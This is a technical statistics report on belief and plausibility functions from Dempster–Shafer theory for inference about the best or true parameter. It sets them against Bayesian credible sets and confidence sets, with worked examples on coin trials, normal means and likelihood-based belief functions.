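# Belief and plausibility functions for locating the best model, compared with Bayesian credible sets and confidence sets

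## Candidate models, the best one, and two kinds of set that may contain it

Belief functions and plausibility functions measure how far evidence supports a statement when the evidence is too limited to determine a single probability. Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in a 1976 book. In statistics, the statements are usually about an unknown parameter, such as that a drug's effect is positive or that two groups have the same mean. Each statement corresponds to a region of possible parameter values. The belief function gives that region a lower number and the plausibility function gives it an upper one, whereas a Bayesian posterior gives it a single probability. Before comparing these approaches, one has to decide what the unknown parameter is, because it can be defined in more than one way.

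### The parameter one is looking for

Take a set of candidate models, each labelled by a parameter value θ. The set of all the labels is the parameter space, Θ. A candidate may be a probability distribution, such as the normal distribution with mean θ, or a prediction rule, such as a neural network whose weights make up θ. To rank the candidates one needs a loss L(θ, z), a number that is larger the worse candidate θ fits an observation z. The risk of a candidate is its expected loss over the whole population,

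R(θ) = E[L(θ, Z)],

and the best parameter, θ₀, is the one with the lowest risk. Nobody can calculate R directly, because nobody knows the distribution of the population. What one has is a sample z₁, …, zₙ and the average loss on it, the empirical risk:

R̂(θ) = (1/n) · [L(θ, z₁) + … + L(θ, zₙ)].

The usual estimate of θ₀ is the value θ̂ that minimizes R̂.

*Valid Inference for Machine Learning Model Parameters* (Dey and Williams, 2023) gives a very small example with two candidates, 0 and 1, each a prediction of how a coin will land. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1. If the coin lands 1 with probability p, then candidate 1 has risk 1 − p and candidate 0 has risk p, so the best parameter is whichever outcome is more likely. Suppose ten tosses give seven 1s. Candidate 1 then has an empirical risk of 0.3 and candidate 0 has 0.7, so the estimate is 1. But a coin with p = 0.45, for which the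 best parameter is 0, gives seven or more 1s in about 10% of ten-toss runs.

With a richer set of candidates, the estimate can be much worse. Dey and Williams also fit polynomials of any degree to points scattered closely around the curve 3x². With four points, a cubic passes through all of them, so its empirical risk is zero. Its actual risk under squared loss is about 78,000, compared with about 0.003 for the best candidate, 3x².

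In that example, one of the candidates generated the data, up to noise, and its label is called the true parameter. Much of classical statistics assumes that a true parameter exists, as does the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning from examples, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Dey and Williams contrast Valiant's theory with the later "agnostic" theory of Michael Kearns and colleagues, which lets the data come from any distribution and aims only at the lowest risk that any candidate attains. When no candidate generated the data, the model is misspecified. It has no true parameter, but it may still have a best one. For example, if the candidates for the points around 3x² are all straight lines, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then no candidate is true, but the line 3x − ½ has the lowest expected squared error, with a risk of about 0.053.

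Unlike the true parameter, the best parameter depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the best single number for summarizing a population is its mean; under absolute loss, it is the median. Dey (2025), in *Valid Inference in Risk Minimization Problems*, treats this dependence as an advantage. The mean of any distribution with finite variance minimizes expected squared loss, so one can ask about the mean without first assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the data are normal. However, one has to choose a loss that reflects what one wants to know. Even when a true parameter exists, the best parameter can differ from it. For example, if the exponential distributions are labeled by their means and the true mean is 1, the best parameter under absolute loss is the median, about 0.69. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that a candidate gives to the data, the true parameter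 is also a best one.

Sometimes there are several best parameters, or none. For a fair coin, both predictions have risk ½. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different θ that computes the same function, so the risk rarely has a unique minimizer. In an example from Dey and Williams, the candidates are the rational numbers, every observation equals π, and the loss is the distance between candidate and observation. No candidate minimizes the risk, because another rational number always lies closer to π. In such cases, the sensible target is the set of parameters whose risk is within some small δ of the infimum.

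### Confidence sets and credible sets

A confidence set is, strictly, a rule. It turns each possible sample S into a subset C(S) of Θ, and it has level 1 − α if

Pr(θ ∈ C(S)) ≥ 1 − α for every θ in Θ,

where the probability runs over the samples that candidate θ might generate. The parameter stays fixed; the sample is random, and therefore so is the set. To aim at the best parameter instead of the true one, replace θ inside the bracket by θ₀ and require the inequality for every population distribution under consideration.

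A credible set starts from a prior distribution π(θ) over the parameter space. If f(z; θ) is the probability (or density) of the data z under candidate θ, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior

π(θ | z) = f(z; θ) π(θ) / ∫ f(z; t) π(t) dt,

and a credible set of level 1 − α is any region that holds at least that share of the posterior probability. Here the data stay fixed at their observed values, and the parameter is what varies. It need not vary in the world. Reid, in *Distributions for Parameters*, calls this probability epistemic, a description of uncertain knowledge, as against the empirical probability of a process that one could repeat. The calculation also takes for granted that some candidate is true, and without that assumption a 95% credible set may cover the best parameter far less often than 95% of the time.

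A confidence set and a Bayesian credible set can be the same interval. Suppose 25 independent observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation 10, and their average is 52. Such an average is normally distributed around θ with standard deviation 10/√25 = 2. Whatever θ is, an interval extending 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 either side of the average therefore contains θ in 95% of samples. Here that 95% confidence interval is 52 ± 3.92, or 48.08 to 55.92. For the credible interval, take a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every real number. This prior is not a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite, but it yields a posterior that is one, a normal distribution with mean 52 and standard deviation 2. The central 95% of that posterior also runs from 48.08 to 55.92.

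A Bayesian can say that, given these data and this prior, θ lies between 48.08 and 55.92 with probability 0.95. Someone using the confidence interval can say only that it came from a procedure that captures θ in 95% of samples. Reid likens this to a statistician's warranty on the procedure, which does not extend to the particular interval.

The two intervals agree only because the prior is flat. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. The credible interval becomes 51 ± 2.77, which is shorter. Over repeated samples, intervals computed this way contain θ 99% of the time if θ is 50 and about 1% of the time if θ is 60. Their coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%, but a 95% confidence set must have at least 95% coverage at every value of θ.

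*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) retells an old example in which the difference between the two statements matters. A ten-metre submersible lies on the sea floor with its rescue hatch halfway along. Two bubbles rise from independent random points along its length. The stretch between the bubbles is a 50% confidence interval for the hatch, because the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch half the time. If they surface nine metres apart, the hatch is certainly between them, but if they surface half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. The procedure's 50% coverage is still correct, but it is a poor guide to where to drop the line once the bubbles have been seen. With a flat prior, the middle half of the positions that remain possible is a 50% credible interval, and it contains the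 hatch half the time at every distance between the bubbles.

Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, was asked whether a parameter has the stated probability of lying in an interval already computed. He replied, as Morey and colleagues quote, "The answer is obviously in the negative." Users have continued to think otherwise, and a 2026 systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports that misunderstandings of the interval are common in every population researchers have examined, including people with long experience.

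### How well supported is this region?

With both confidence sets and credible sets, the user chooses a level, such as 95%, and gets back a region. Often, though, the user already has a region and wants a level for it. *The problem of regions* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1998) starts with a researcher who estimates the shape of a distribution, notices that it has two peaks, and wonders how much confidence the second peak deserves. The statement "the distribution has two peaks" corresponds to a region of the parameter space, but its shape is too awkward for anyone to have produced it by asking for a 95% set. Dey and Williams have in mind statements such as "the first two components of θ₀ are both zero", or that a network's best weights are sparse.

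A posterior gives a number for any region A: add up the posterior probability inside it. In the normal example, the probability that θ exceeds 50 is 0.84. (It does less well with a claim like "both components are zero". A posterior with an ordinary density gives that region probability zero whatever the data, unless the prior put a lump of probability there beforehand.)

The standard way to score a region with confidence sets is to invert them, which means varying the level. The level starts very low, so that the interval around 52 is tiny, and rises until the interval touches the region. Suppose region B runs from 54 to 55, and the larger region A includes everything from 54 upwards. The interval reaches both regions when it stretches from 50 to 54, at a level of 68%. B and A therefore get the same score, although A also includes every value above 55. The posterior probabilities are 0.09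 for B and 0.16 for A.

Dey and Williams illustrate the problem with a drawing of a confidence set around the sample estimate and two regions, B lying inside A. Inversion assigns both regions the same confidence, 1 − α. Dey and Williams object that the confidence in B should clearly be less than or equal to the confidence in A, but equal confidences satisfy that requirement. Their further objection, that the assignment is inefficient, is valid. Inversion uses only the level at which the expanding confidence set reaches some edge of a region. A test of the hypothesis "θ₀ lies in A" that uses so little information will often fail to reject the hypothesis when it is false.

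Patriota (2012), in *A classical measure of evidence for general null hypotheses*, turns inversion into a general measure by defining the score of A as the largest α for which the confidence region of level 1 − α still meets A. In the normal example both regions score 0.32. The measure can give a region the same score as a larger one that contains it, but never a higher score, whereas ordinary p-values can be higher for the smaller region. Patriota's example has 100 observations of a pair of quantities with unit variances, whose sample means are 0.14 and −0.16. The standard tests give a p-value of 0.10 for the claim that both true means are zero and 0.03 for the claim that they are equal. At the usual 5% threshold one would reject the second claim but not the first, which cannot be right, since two means that are both zero are equal. Patriota's measure puts the claims in the correct order,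 with scores of about 0.104 for both means being zero and 0.105 for the means being equal.

That correction reduces power, which bothers Dey and Williams. A score of 0.105 is much weaker evidence against equal means than a p-value of 0.03. Setting a separate threshold for each hypothesis could restore the lost power, but Patriota concedes that the contradictions would then return.

Inversion also doesn't measure how strongly the data support a region. A high score shows only that the data have failed to exclude it. For example, the region where θ exceeds 50 contains the estimate, 52, so every interval overlaps it and it scores 1, the maximum. A very narrow region around 52 would also score 1. The two regions differ in how the opposite statements score. "θ is 50 or less" scores 0.32, while "θ is outside the narrow region" scores nearly 1.

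Belief and plausibility keep both pieces of information. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes how a random set gives every region A a lower number, the belief bel(A), and an upper number, the plausibility pl(A). Here the random set is the interval around 52 with its level chosen at random. The plausibility is the probability that the set overlaps A. The belief is the probability that the set lies wholly inside A, which equals 1 minus the plausibility of the region outside A. The statement "θ exceeds 50" has belief 0.68 and plausibility 1, and its posterior probability of 0.84 lies between them. The statement "θ is at least 54" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.32. In both cases the difference is 0.32, a probability that counts neither for nor against the statement. Dempster calls this the "don't know" probability.

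## How belief and plausibility are defined over sets of parameters

Drawing the level of a confidence interval at random, as in the example with the average of 52, is one case of a general construction. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, begins with an ordinary probability μ on a set of outcomes u. A map Γ assigns to each outcome a subset Γ(u) of the parameter space Θ, containing the parameter values that are still possible if that outcome occurred. Because u varies by chance, so does Γ(u), which makes it a random set. Then for any region A of Θ,

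bel(A) = μ(outcomes u for which Γ(u) lies wholly inside A),

pl(A) = μ(outcomes u for which Γ(u) has a point in common with A).

If each Γ(u) held only one parameter value, μ would carry over to Θ as an ordinary probability distribution. When Γ(u) holds several values, some inside A and some outside, the set-up does not determine whether the probability of u should count towards A. Dempster leaves this open and reports both bel(A), the smallest probability that could go to A, and pl(A), the largest.

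In the normal example, u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and Γ(u) is the central interval around 52 with level u. That interval lies entirely above 50 whenever u is less than 0.68, so the belief that θ exceeds 50 is 0.68.

Dempster also allows outcomes for which Γ(u) is empty. These arise when Dempster's rule of combination pools two sources of evidence by intersecting their sets, and some of those sets have no members in common. Dempster discards these outcomes and rescales the remaining probability to total one. From here on, this report assumes that every Γ(u) has at least one member.

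The probability μ describes uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence, not how the parameter arose. *Representation of evidence* (Denœux, 2016) illustrates this with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness who is drunk 20% of the time reports having seen a man. If the witness was sober, the murderer is in the set {Peter, John}. If not, the testimony is worthless and all three remain suspects. "The murderer is a man" therefore has belief 0.8, the probability that the witness was sober, and plausibility 1. "Peter did it" has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and "Mary did it" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. Giving Peter a single probability would require dividing the 0.8 between him and John, and the testimony gives no grounds for any particular division.

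Denœux warns that the term "random set" can mislead here, because nobody is drawing a set at random. There is one murderer, and chance affects only what the testimony means. The same mathematics also covers sets that do vary randomly. To locate the best parameter, Dey and Williams use the near-minimizer set, which contains all parameters whose empirical risk is within ε of the lowest. This set changes from sample to sample, and μ is then the probability distribution over samples.

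### Masses on subsets

When Θ is finite, there is a simpler way to write all this down, which Shafer made the starting point of the 1976 book. Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, restates it. Give each subset B of Θ a mass m(B) that is zero or more, with no mass on the empty set and a total of 1. Then

bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B inside A,

pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that meet A.

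In Dempster's terms, m(B) is the probability that Γ(u) is exactly B. A mass on {Peter, John} supports "one of these two" without favouring either. The belief in {Peter, John} can be larger than this mass because it also includes any masses on Peter alone and on John alone.

Shafer explains the masses with a story about codes. Someone picks a code at random from a known list, with known chances, and uses it to encode a true message. The recipient doesn't know which code was used, so they decode the message with each one in turn. Each attempt gives a statement of the form "the truth is in B", and the mass of B is the total chance of the codes that produce that statement. A suitable list of codes can give any masses. Shafer offers the story as a standard of comparison, so one can judge real evidence to be about as strong as a particular coded message.

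Masses are not always available on an infinite parameter space. In the normal example, each particular interval has probability zero, so there are no positive masses to add up, but the definition through Γ and μ still works.

Suppose there are three candidate models, a, b and c, and two alternative bodies of evidence about which is best. The first gives mass 0.5 to {a}, 0.3 to {a, b} and 0.2 to {a, b, c}. The second gives 0.4 to {a}, 0.2 to {b}, 0.3 to {a, b} and 0.1 to {a, b, c}. Under the second, the belief in {b} is 0.2, because {b} is the only set with mass that lies inside {b}. Its plausibility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, because {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} all contain b.

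| The best model is in | First evidence: bel | First evidence: pl | Second evidence: bel | Second evidence: pl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| {b} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {c} | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| {a, b} | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| {b, c} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Rules that belief and plausibility obey

Write Aᶜ for the part of Θ outside A. A non-empty set either lies wholly inside A or has a point in Aᶜ, and it can't do both. The probabilities of these two events therefore add up to 1:

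bel(A) + pl(Aᶜ) = 1.

This duality means that either function determines the other. In the table, the belief in {a, b} under the first evidence is 0.8 and the plausibility of {c} is 0.2. We also have bel(A) ≤ pl(A), since a non-empty set that lies inside A also meets A.

Ordinary probabilities of regions that don't overlap add up. Beliefs only satisfy an inequality, called superadditivity: if A and B have no point in common, then

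bel(A ∪ B) ≥ bel(A) + bel(B).

Every set inside A or inside B is also inside their union, but the union can also contain sets that straddle the two regions, and these count towards the belief of neither A nor B. Under the second evidence, {a} has belief 0.4 and {b} has belief 0.2, while {a, b} has belief 0.9. The remaining 0.3 is the mass on {a, b} itself. The plausibility of the union, in contrast, is at most the sum of the two plausibilities, because a straddling set counts once for the union and twice in the sum.

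If A and B overlap, the sum bel(A) + bel(B) counts the sets inside the overlap twice, so one has to subtract them:

bel(A ∪ B) ≥ bel(A) + bel(B) − bel(A ∩ B).

Probabilities satisfy this inequality with an equals sign, which gives the inclusion–exclusion formula. For beliefs, the left side can be larger because some mass may be on sets that fit inside the union but inside neither region. With A = {a, c} and B = {b, c}, the second body of evidence gives 1 on the left and 0.4 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.6 on the right. The difference of 0.4 is the mass on {a, b} plus the mass on {a, b, c}.

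Similar but longer inequalities hold for three regions, four, and so on. Denœux states the theorem that, on a finite Θ, a function that is 0 on the empty set and 1 on Θ is a belief function exactly when it satisfies all these inequalities. Subtraction then gives the masses. For example, the mass on {a, b} is bel({a, b}) − bel({a}) − bel({b}), or 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls taking the inequalities as axioms in a doctoral dissertation to give degrees of belief their own theory, as Kolmogorov's axioms had done for probability.

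### Nested sets and possibility measures

The contour is the plausibility of each single parameter value. Under the first evidence, it is 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.2 for c. These three numbers determine the whole plausibility column, because the plausibility of any set of models is the highest contour value in it. For example, {b, c} has plausibility 0.5. A plausibility function with this property is called a possibility measure, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978.

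The second evidence fails the test. Its contour values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, but {a, b} has plausibility 1.

The difference arises because the sets in the first case are nested, with {a} inside {a, b} and {a, b} inside {a, b, c}. For any region A, the smallest nested set that meets A contains some point θ of A, and all the larger sets contain θ too. So the sets that meet A are exactly the sets that contain θ, and pl(A) equals the plausibility of θ alone. With the second evidence, {a} and {b} both meet the region {a, b} but have no point in common, so no single model is as plausible as the region.

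On a finite Θ the converse also holds, so every possibility measure comes from nested masses. Sorting the models from highest to lowest contour value and taking successive differences recovers the masses. For models a, b and c with contour values 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the masses are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on {a}, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on {a, b}, and 0.2 on {a, b, c}. No other masses produce the same plausibility function, because a plausibility function determines its masses.

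When the sets that carry mass are not nested, the contour may not determine the belief and plausibility of every set. Suppose a third body of evidence gives mass 0.3 to {a}, 0.1 to {b}, 0.5 to {a, b} and 0.1 to {c}. Its contour is 0.8 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.1 for c, the same as for the second body of evidence. But the belief in {c} is now 0.1 instead of 0, and the plausibility of {a, b} drops from 1 to 0.9.

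The intervals around 52 are also nested, because each interval contains every interval of lower level. This is why the regions from 54 to 55 and from 54 upwards both scored 0.32. A possibility measure depends only on the contour's highest value in a region, and because the contour falls away from 52, that value is at 54 in both regions. Patriota's measure behaves in the same way. In these terms, Dey and Williams are objecting to nesting when they complain that inverting a confidence set wastes information.

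If any of the nested sets lies inside A, then all of them meet A, so a hypothesis can have positive belief only if its plausibility is 1. Nested evidence can therefore support A or Aᶜ, but not both. The second evidence is not nested, and it gives support of 0.4 to a and 0.2 to "b or c".

### "Don't know", and the uniform prior

Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, expresses the same information with three probabilities that add up to 1. For a hypothesis A, the probability "for" is bel(A), the probability "against" is bel(Aᶜ), and the probability of "don't know" is pl(A) − bel(A). Under the first evidence, "a is the best model" has 0.5 for, 0 against and 0.5 don't know. Under the second, it has 0.4 for, 0.2 against and 0.4 don't know. The "don't know" probability measures how much of the evidence does not bear on the question. It is not the probability of a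 third state of the world, because a either is or isn't the best model.

Dempster argues that every analysis has a "don't know" category, even if it is hidden. Suppose a counter records five rare events in an hour. Without a model connecting one hour to the next, any non-trivial claim about the second hour's count gets 0 for, 0 against and 1 for "don't know". A Bayesian analysis assigns 0 to "don't know" for every statement it covers, but it always leaves out other questions, and leaving them out amounts to claiming to know nothing relevant about them.

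At one extreme, all the mass is on Θ, which represents total ignorance. Every hypothesis other than Θ then has belief 0, and every hypothesis except the empty one has plausibility 1. Shafer lists this way of representing ignorance among the features that attracted readers to his 1976 book.

Bayesians traditionally represent ignorance with a uniform prior, which gives each of three models a probability of 1/3. One objection is that someone who knows the model was picked by a fair three-way lottery would assign the same probabilities, despite knowing much more. Belief functions distinguish these cases. Someone who knows about the lottery gives each model a belief and a plausibility of 1/3, while someone who knows nothing gives each a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

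A more serious difficulty is that "uniform" depends on how one labels the candidates. Suppose c turns out to be two models that had been lumped together. A uniform prior on the resulting four models lowers the probability of a from 1/3 to 1/4, although no one has learned anything about a. With a continuous parameter, the same problem arises without changing the list of candidates. Let θ be the probability that a coin lands heads. A uniform prior on θ gives probability 1/2 to "θ is less than 1/2". But one could also label each coin by φ = θ², the probability of two heads in a row. The same hypothesis about the same coins is then "φ is less than 1/4", and a uniform prior on φ gives it probability 1/4. A mass of 1 on the whole parameter space is unaffected, because relabelling the candidates still leaves all of them in the set.

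This is a problem for the rule "if you know nothing, use a uniform prior", but not for a Bayesian who has reasons for a particular prior and converts it correctly from θ to φ. Some priors also give the same answers however the parameter is expressed. The best known, Harold Jeffreys's, gives probability 1/3 to "θ is less than 1/4" for the coin, which is still a definite number before anyone has tossed it. A belief function that represents total ignorance assigns no such probability, so it ranks no hypothesis above any other.

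At the other extreme, every random set is a single point. A single point lies inside A if and only if it meets A, so belief equals plausibility, "don't know" is zero for every hypothesis, and belief is additive rather than only superadditive. A Bayesian posterior is therefore a special case of a belief function. On a finite Θ, belief and plausibility are equal for every hypothesis only in this case. If a set with two or more members has positive mass, it meets each member's singleton without lying inside it, so each member has a plausibility greater than its belief.

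### The credal set, and whether there is anything to bound

Any belief function on a finite Θ also determines a set of ordinary probability distributions. The credal set contains every distribution P with

bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ pl(A) for every region A.

Each member of the credal set comes from dividing every mass among the points of its set. Under the second evidence, the 0.3 on {a, b} may go to a, to b, or partly to each, and the 0.1 on {a, b, c} may go anywhere. The probability of a is therefore at most 0.8, which is its plausibility, and at least 0.4, which is its belief. Dempster's 1967 paper proves that this procedure yields the whole credal set and that some member attains each bound. It also finds the corners of the credal set by putting the models in every possible order and, for each order, giving each mass to the first model in its set. In this example, the six possible orders give only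 four different corners, with probabilities for a, b and c of (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). All other members are mixtures of these. Under total ignorance, the credal set contains every distribution on Θ, including the uniform one.

Many sets of distributions are not the credal set of any belief function. One of Dempster's examples amounts to knowing only that none of three models, a, b and c, has a probability above 1/2. The lowest possible probability is then 0 for each single model and 1/2 for each pair. To reproduce these lower bounds, each of the three pairs would need a mass of 1/2. Those masses add up to 1.5, so {a, b, c} would need a mass of −1/2 to bring the total to 1, but masses cannot be negative. The bounds pass the inclusion–exclusion test for two regions but fail it for three.

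The arithmetic is consistent with reading bel(A) and pl(A) as lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability of A. Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) defend a reading of this kind in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*. They interpret the calculus within classical probability theory, using intervals of possible values to represent ignorance about probabilities, and see no need for a non-probabilistic or subjectivist account. Cuzzolin notes that some authors class belief functions under robust statistics for a similar reason.

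Shafer has objected to this for decades. *Constructive Probability* grants that every belief function is mathematically a system of lower bounds, but someone who states bounds is comparing the evidence to knowledge that chance produces the truth according to one of several possible laws, while someone who states a belief function is comparing it to a message whose meaning depends on chance. *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* explains that Shafer meant the name "belief function" to distinguish the two, and expresses disappointment that the argument was still going on. Its main point is that a bound on a frequency requires a correct frequency to bound. The burglary rate in Los Angeles is a frequency, but it may not be the relevant one for a particular house on a particular sunny afternoon. Several other rates may have an equally good claim to be relevant, or no rate may have a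 good one.

Dempster's position is less clear. The 1967 paper uses the terms upper and lower probabilities, and course slides from NC State (2022) place Dempster's view closer to the theory of imprecise probabilities than Shafer's. But by 2007 Dempster thought that those terms had invited confusion, and denied that they implied a true probability between the bounds, "since true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory". Neither founder wanted to separate the theory from probability altogether. In their foreword to Yager and Liu's (2007) collection of reprints, *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, Dempster and Shafer call it a way of using probability. Smets, in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, counts five interpretations and blames most of the confusion and errors in the literature on calling them all "Dempster–Shafer theory".

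The dispute affects calculations as well as terminology. If new evidence rules out part of Θ, conditioning every distribution in the credal set generally gives wider intervals than Dempster's rule does.

Shafer's objection seems right for a hypothesis about the best parameter. If θ₀ is a fixed value, the frequency with which it lies in A can only be 0 or 1, so the bounds would have to be on somebody's degree of belief, which depends on that person's prior. In the normal example, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 50 lay between the belief and the plausibility under the flat prior, but it is about 0.00003 under a normal prior with mean 45 and standard deviation 1. The belief of 0.68 correctly describes the random interval, but it is not a lower bound on the probability that a Bayesian with the same data may assign to the hypothesis.

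## Two early ways to turn data into a belief function on parameters

Using belief functions in statistics requires a rule that turns a sample into a random set of parameters. Dempster proposed one in 1966, and Shafer proposed a simpler one, based on the likelihood, in his 1976 book. Both rules assume that one of the candidates generated the data, so the target is the true parameter. The example for both rules is ten independent trials with the same unknown success probability θ, seven of which succeeded. The hypothesis is that θ is above 0.5.

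### Dempster's method

Dempster (1966), in *New Methods for Reasoning Towards Posterior Distributions Based on Sample Data*, extended an argument that Ronald Fisher had introduced in the 1930s under the name "fiducial". Take the average of 52 from the normal example, with its standard deviation of 2. One can write any such average as

average = θ + 2Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable that nobody observes. Before sampling, Z has this distribution whatever θ is. Fisher's step is to go on using the distribution after the data are in, which Martin, Zhang and Liu (2010), in *Dempster–Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs*, describe as "continuing to believe" it. Since 52 = θ + 2Z, θ must equal 52 − 2Z. This gives θ a normal distribution with mean 52 and standard deviation 2, without any prior.

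This is the flat-prior posterior again. Each value of Z leaves only one possible θ, so belief and plausibility are equal, unlike those from the confidence interval with a random level.

Fisher restricted himself to continuous data. With counts, one value of the unobserved variable is usually compatible with many values of θ, and Dempster kept them all. For a single trial, let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the trial succeed if U ≤ θ and fail otherwise, so that success has probability θ. The compatible values of θ are those from U up to 1 after a success and those below U after a failure.

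Ten trials have ten independent uniform numbers. The parameter has to be at least as large as the seven that belong to successes, and smaller than the three that belong to failures. This is possible only if those seven are the smallest of the ten, which has probability 1/120, because there are 120 ways to choose seven numbers out of ten. Dempster discards the other cases, which are inconsistent with the data, and rescales. The random set is then the interval from U₍₇₎ to U₍₈₎, the seventh and eighth smallest of ten uniform numbers.

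This interval lies wholly above 0.5 if at most six of the ten numbers fall below 0.5. Each number does so with probability ½, so the calculation is the same as for at most six heads in ten tosses of a fair coin:

bel(θ > 0.5) = 1 − (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024 = 848/1024 = 0.828.

The interval has some part above 0.5 if at most seven numbers fall below 0.5:

pl(θ > 0.5) = 1 − (45 + 10 + 1)/1024 = 968/1024 = 0.945.

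The difference, 120/1024 or 0.117, is the probability that exactly seven numbers fall below 0.5, so that the interval straddles it.

Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, derives the same interval by combining the trials one at a time and finds that its two ends have the distributions Beta(7, 4) and Beta(8, 3). A Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior is Beta(8, 4), which is also the distribution of the eighth smallest of eleven uniform numbers. Therefore

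P(θ > 0.5) = 1 − (165 + 55 + 11 + 1)/2048 = 1816/2048 = 0.887.

The posterior probability is exactly halfway between the belief and the plausibility here only because the threshold is 0.5. For a threshold t, it equals the belief plus a fraction 1 − t of the gap between the two.

The same construction bounds the probability of success on the next trial. Dempster's lower probability is 7/11 (0.636) and his upper probability is 8/11 (0.727). The uniform prior gives 8/12 (0.667).

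The bounds move closer together as the amount of data grows. For the hypothesis "θ is above t", the gap between them is the binomial probability of the observed count when the success probability is t. This gap is at most 0.267 for seven successes in ten trials and at most 0.028 for 700 in 1,000. Dempster's paper, which Yager and Liu reprint, shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n and that both bounds approach the normal distribution that a Bayesian would reach from any well-behaved prior.

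The doubtful step is keeping the distribution of U unchanged after seeing the data. Suppose a single trial succeeds. Dempster leaves U uniform because a success is possible at every value of U. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on θ would revise the distribution because small values of U make success more likely. The probability that U is below 0.5 would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Dempster replies that this revision requires a probability law for θ, and that assuming such a law without being able to specify it is "intellectually wasteful and possibly deceptive". If a prior is available, Dempster's rule combines it with the data and gives the Bayesian result. Keeping the distribution is therefore a policy for people without a prior. Under this policy, the data count as evidence about U only by excluding some of its values, and the policy itself cannot be justified from the data.

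### The likelihood method

The second method needs no unobserved variable. The likelihood L(θ) is the probability of the data under θ, which here is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Dividing by its maximum gives the contour:

pl(θ) = L(θ) / max L.

The corresponding random set contains every θ whose contour value is at least ω, where ω is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These sets are nested, so the plausibility of a region is again the highest contour value in that region.

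The likelihood is highest at θ = 0.7, where θ⁷(1 − θ)³ is 0.0022236. At 0.5 it is 0.0009766. The contour at 0.5 is therefore 0.439, and since the contour rises all the way from 0 to 0.7, this is also the plausibility that θ is 0.5 or less. Hence

bel(θ > 0.5) = 1 − 0.439 = 0.561,

and pl(θ > 0.5) = 1, because the region contains the peak.

The same arithmetic gives values for other hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Dempster: bel | Dempster: pl | Uniform prior: probability | Likelihood: bel | Likelihood: pl |
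|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ above 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.945 | 0.887 | 0.561 | 1 |
| θ above 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.617 | 0.430 | 0 | 1 |
| θ from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.194 | 1 |
| θ exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.117 | 0 | 0 | 0.439 |

Shafer gave no formal argument for the method in 1976. Denœux derives it from three requirements in *Likelihood-based belief function* (2022, first published in 2014). The belief function should depend on the data only through the likelihood, and combining it with a prior by Dempster's rule should give the Bayesian posterior. It should also be the least informative belief function that meets these two conditions.

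The requirement about the likelihood is called the likelihood principle. Suppose the experimenter had planned to stop at the third failure, and it came on the tenth trial. The probability of this result is 36θ⁷(1 − θ)³, whereas the probability of seven successes in ten fixed trials is 120θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The constants cancel in the contour, so the belief is 0.561 under either plan. A p-value, however, depends on the plan. The one-sided p-value against θ = 0.5 is 0.172 for ten fixed trials and 0.090 for stopping at the third failure. Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle in 1962 from two others, sufficiency and conditionality. Most statisticians, though not all, accept those two principles, as Denœux notes.

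To check the requirement about priors, let the prior give probability π(θ) to each of a finite list of values. In belief-function terms, it is a random set that always contains a single point. Dempster's rule draws a point from the prior and, independently, one of the likelihood sets, and intersects them. The intersection is {θ} if the likelihood set contains θ, which has probability pl(θ), and is otherwise empty. After the empty cases are discarded and the rest rescaled, the probability of θ is

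π(θ) pl(θ) / Σ π(t) pl(t) = π(θ) L(θ) / Σ π(t) L(t),

where the sums run over all values t on the list. The maximum of L cancels, leaving Bayes' theorem. For example, if the prior gives ½ each to θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, the contour values 0.439 and 1 lead to posterior probabilities of 0.305 and 0.695.

This calculation uses only the contour, so every belief function whose contour is proportional to the likelihood passes. Dempster's does, because its contour is 120θ⁷(1 − θ)³, the probability that exactly seven of ten uniform numbers fall below θ. The contour is 0.117 at θ = 0.5 and 0.267 at θ = 0.7, which gives the same posterior probabilities of 0.305 and 0.695.

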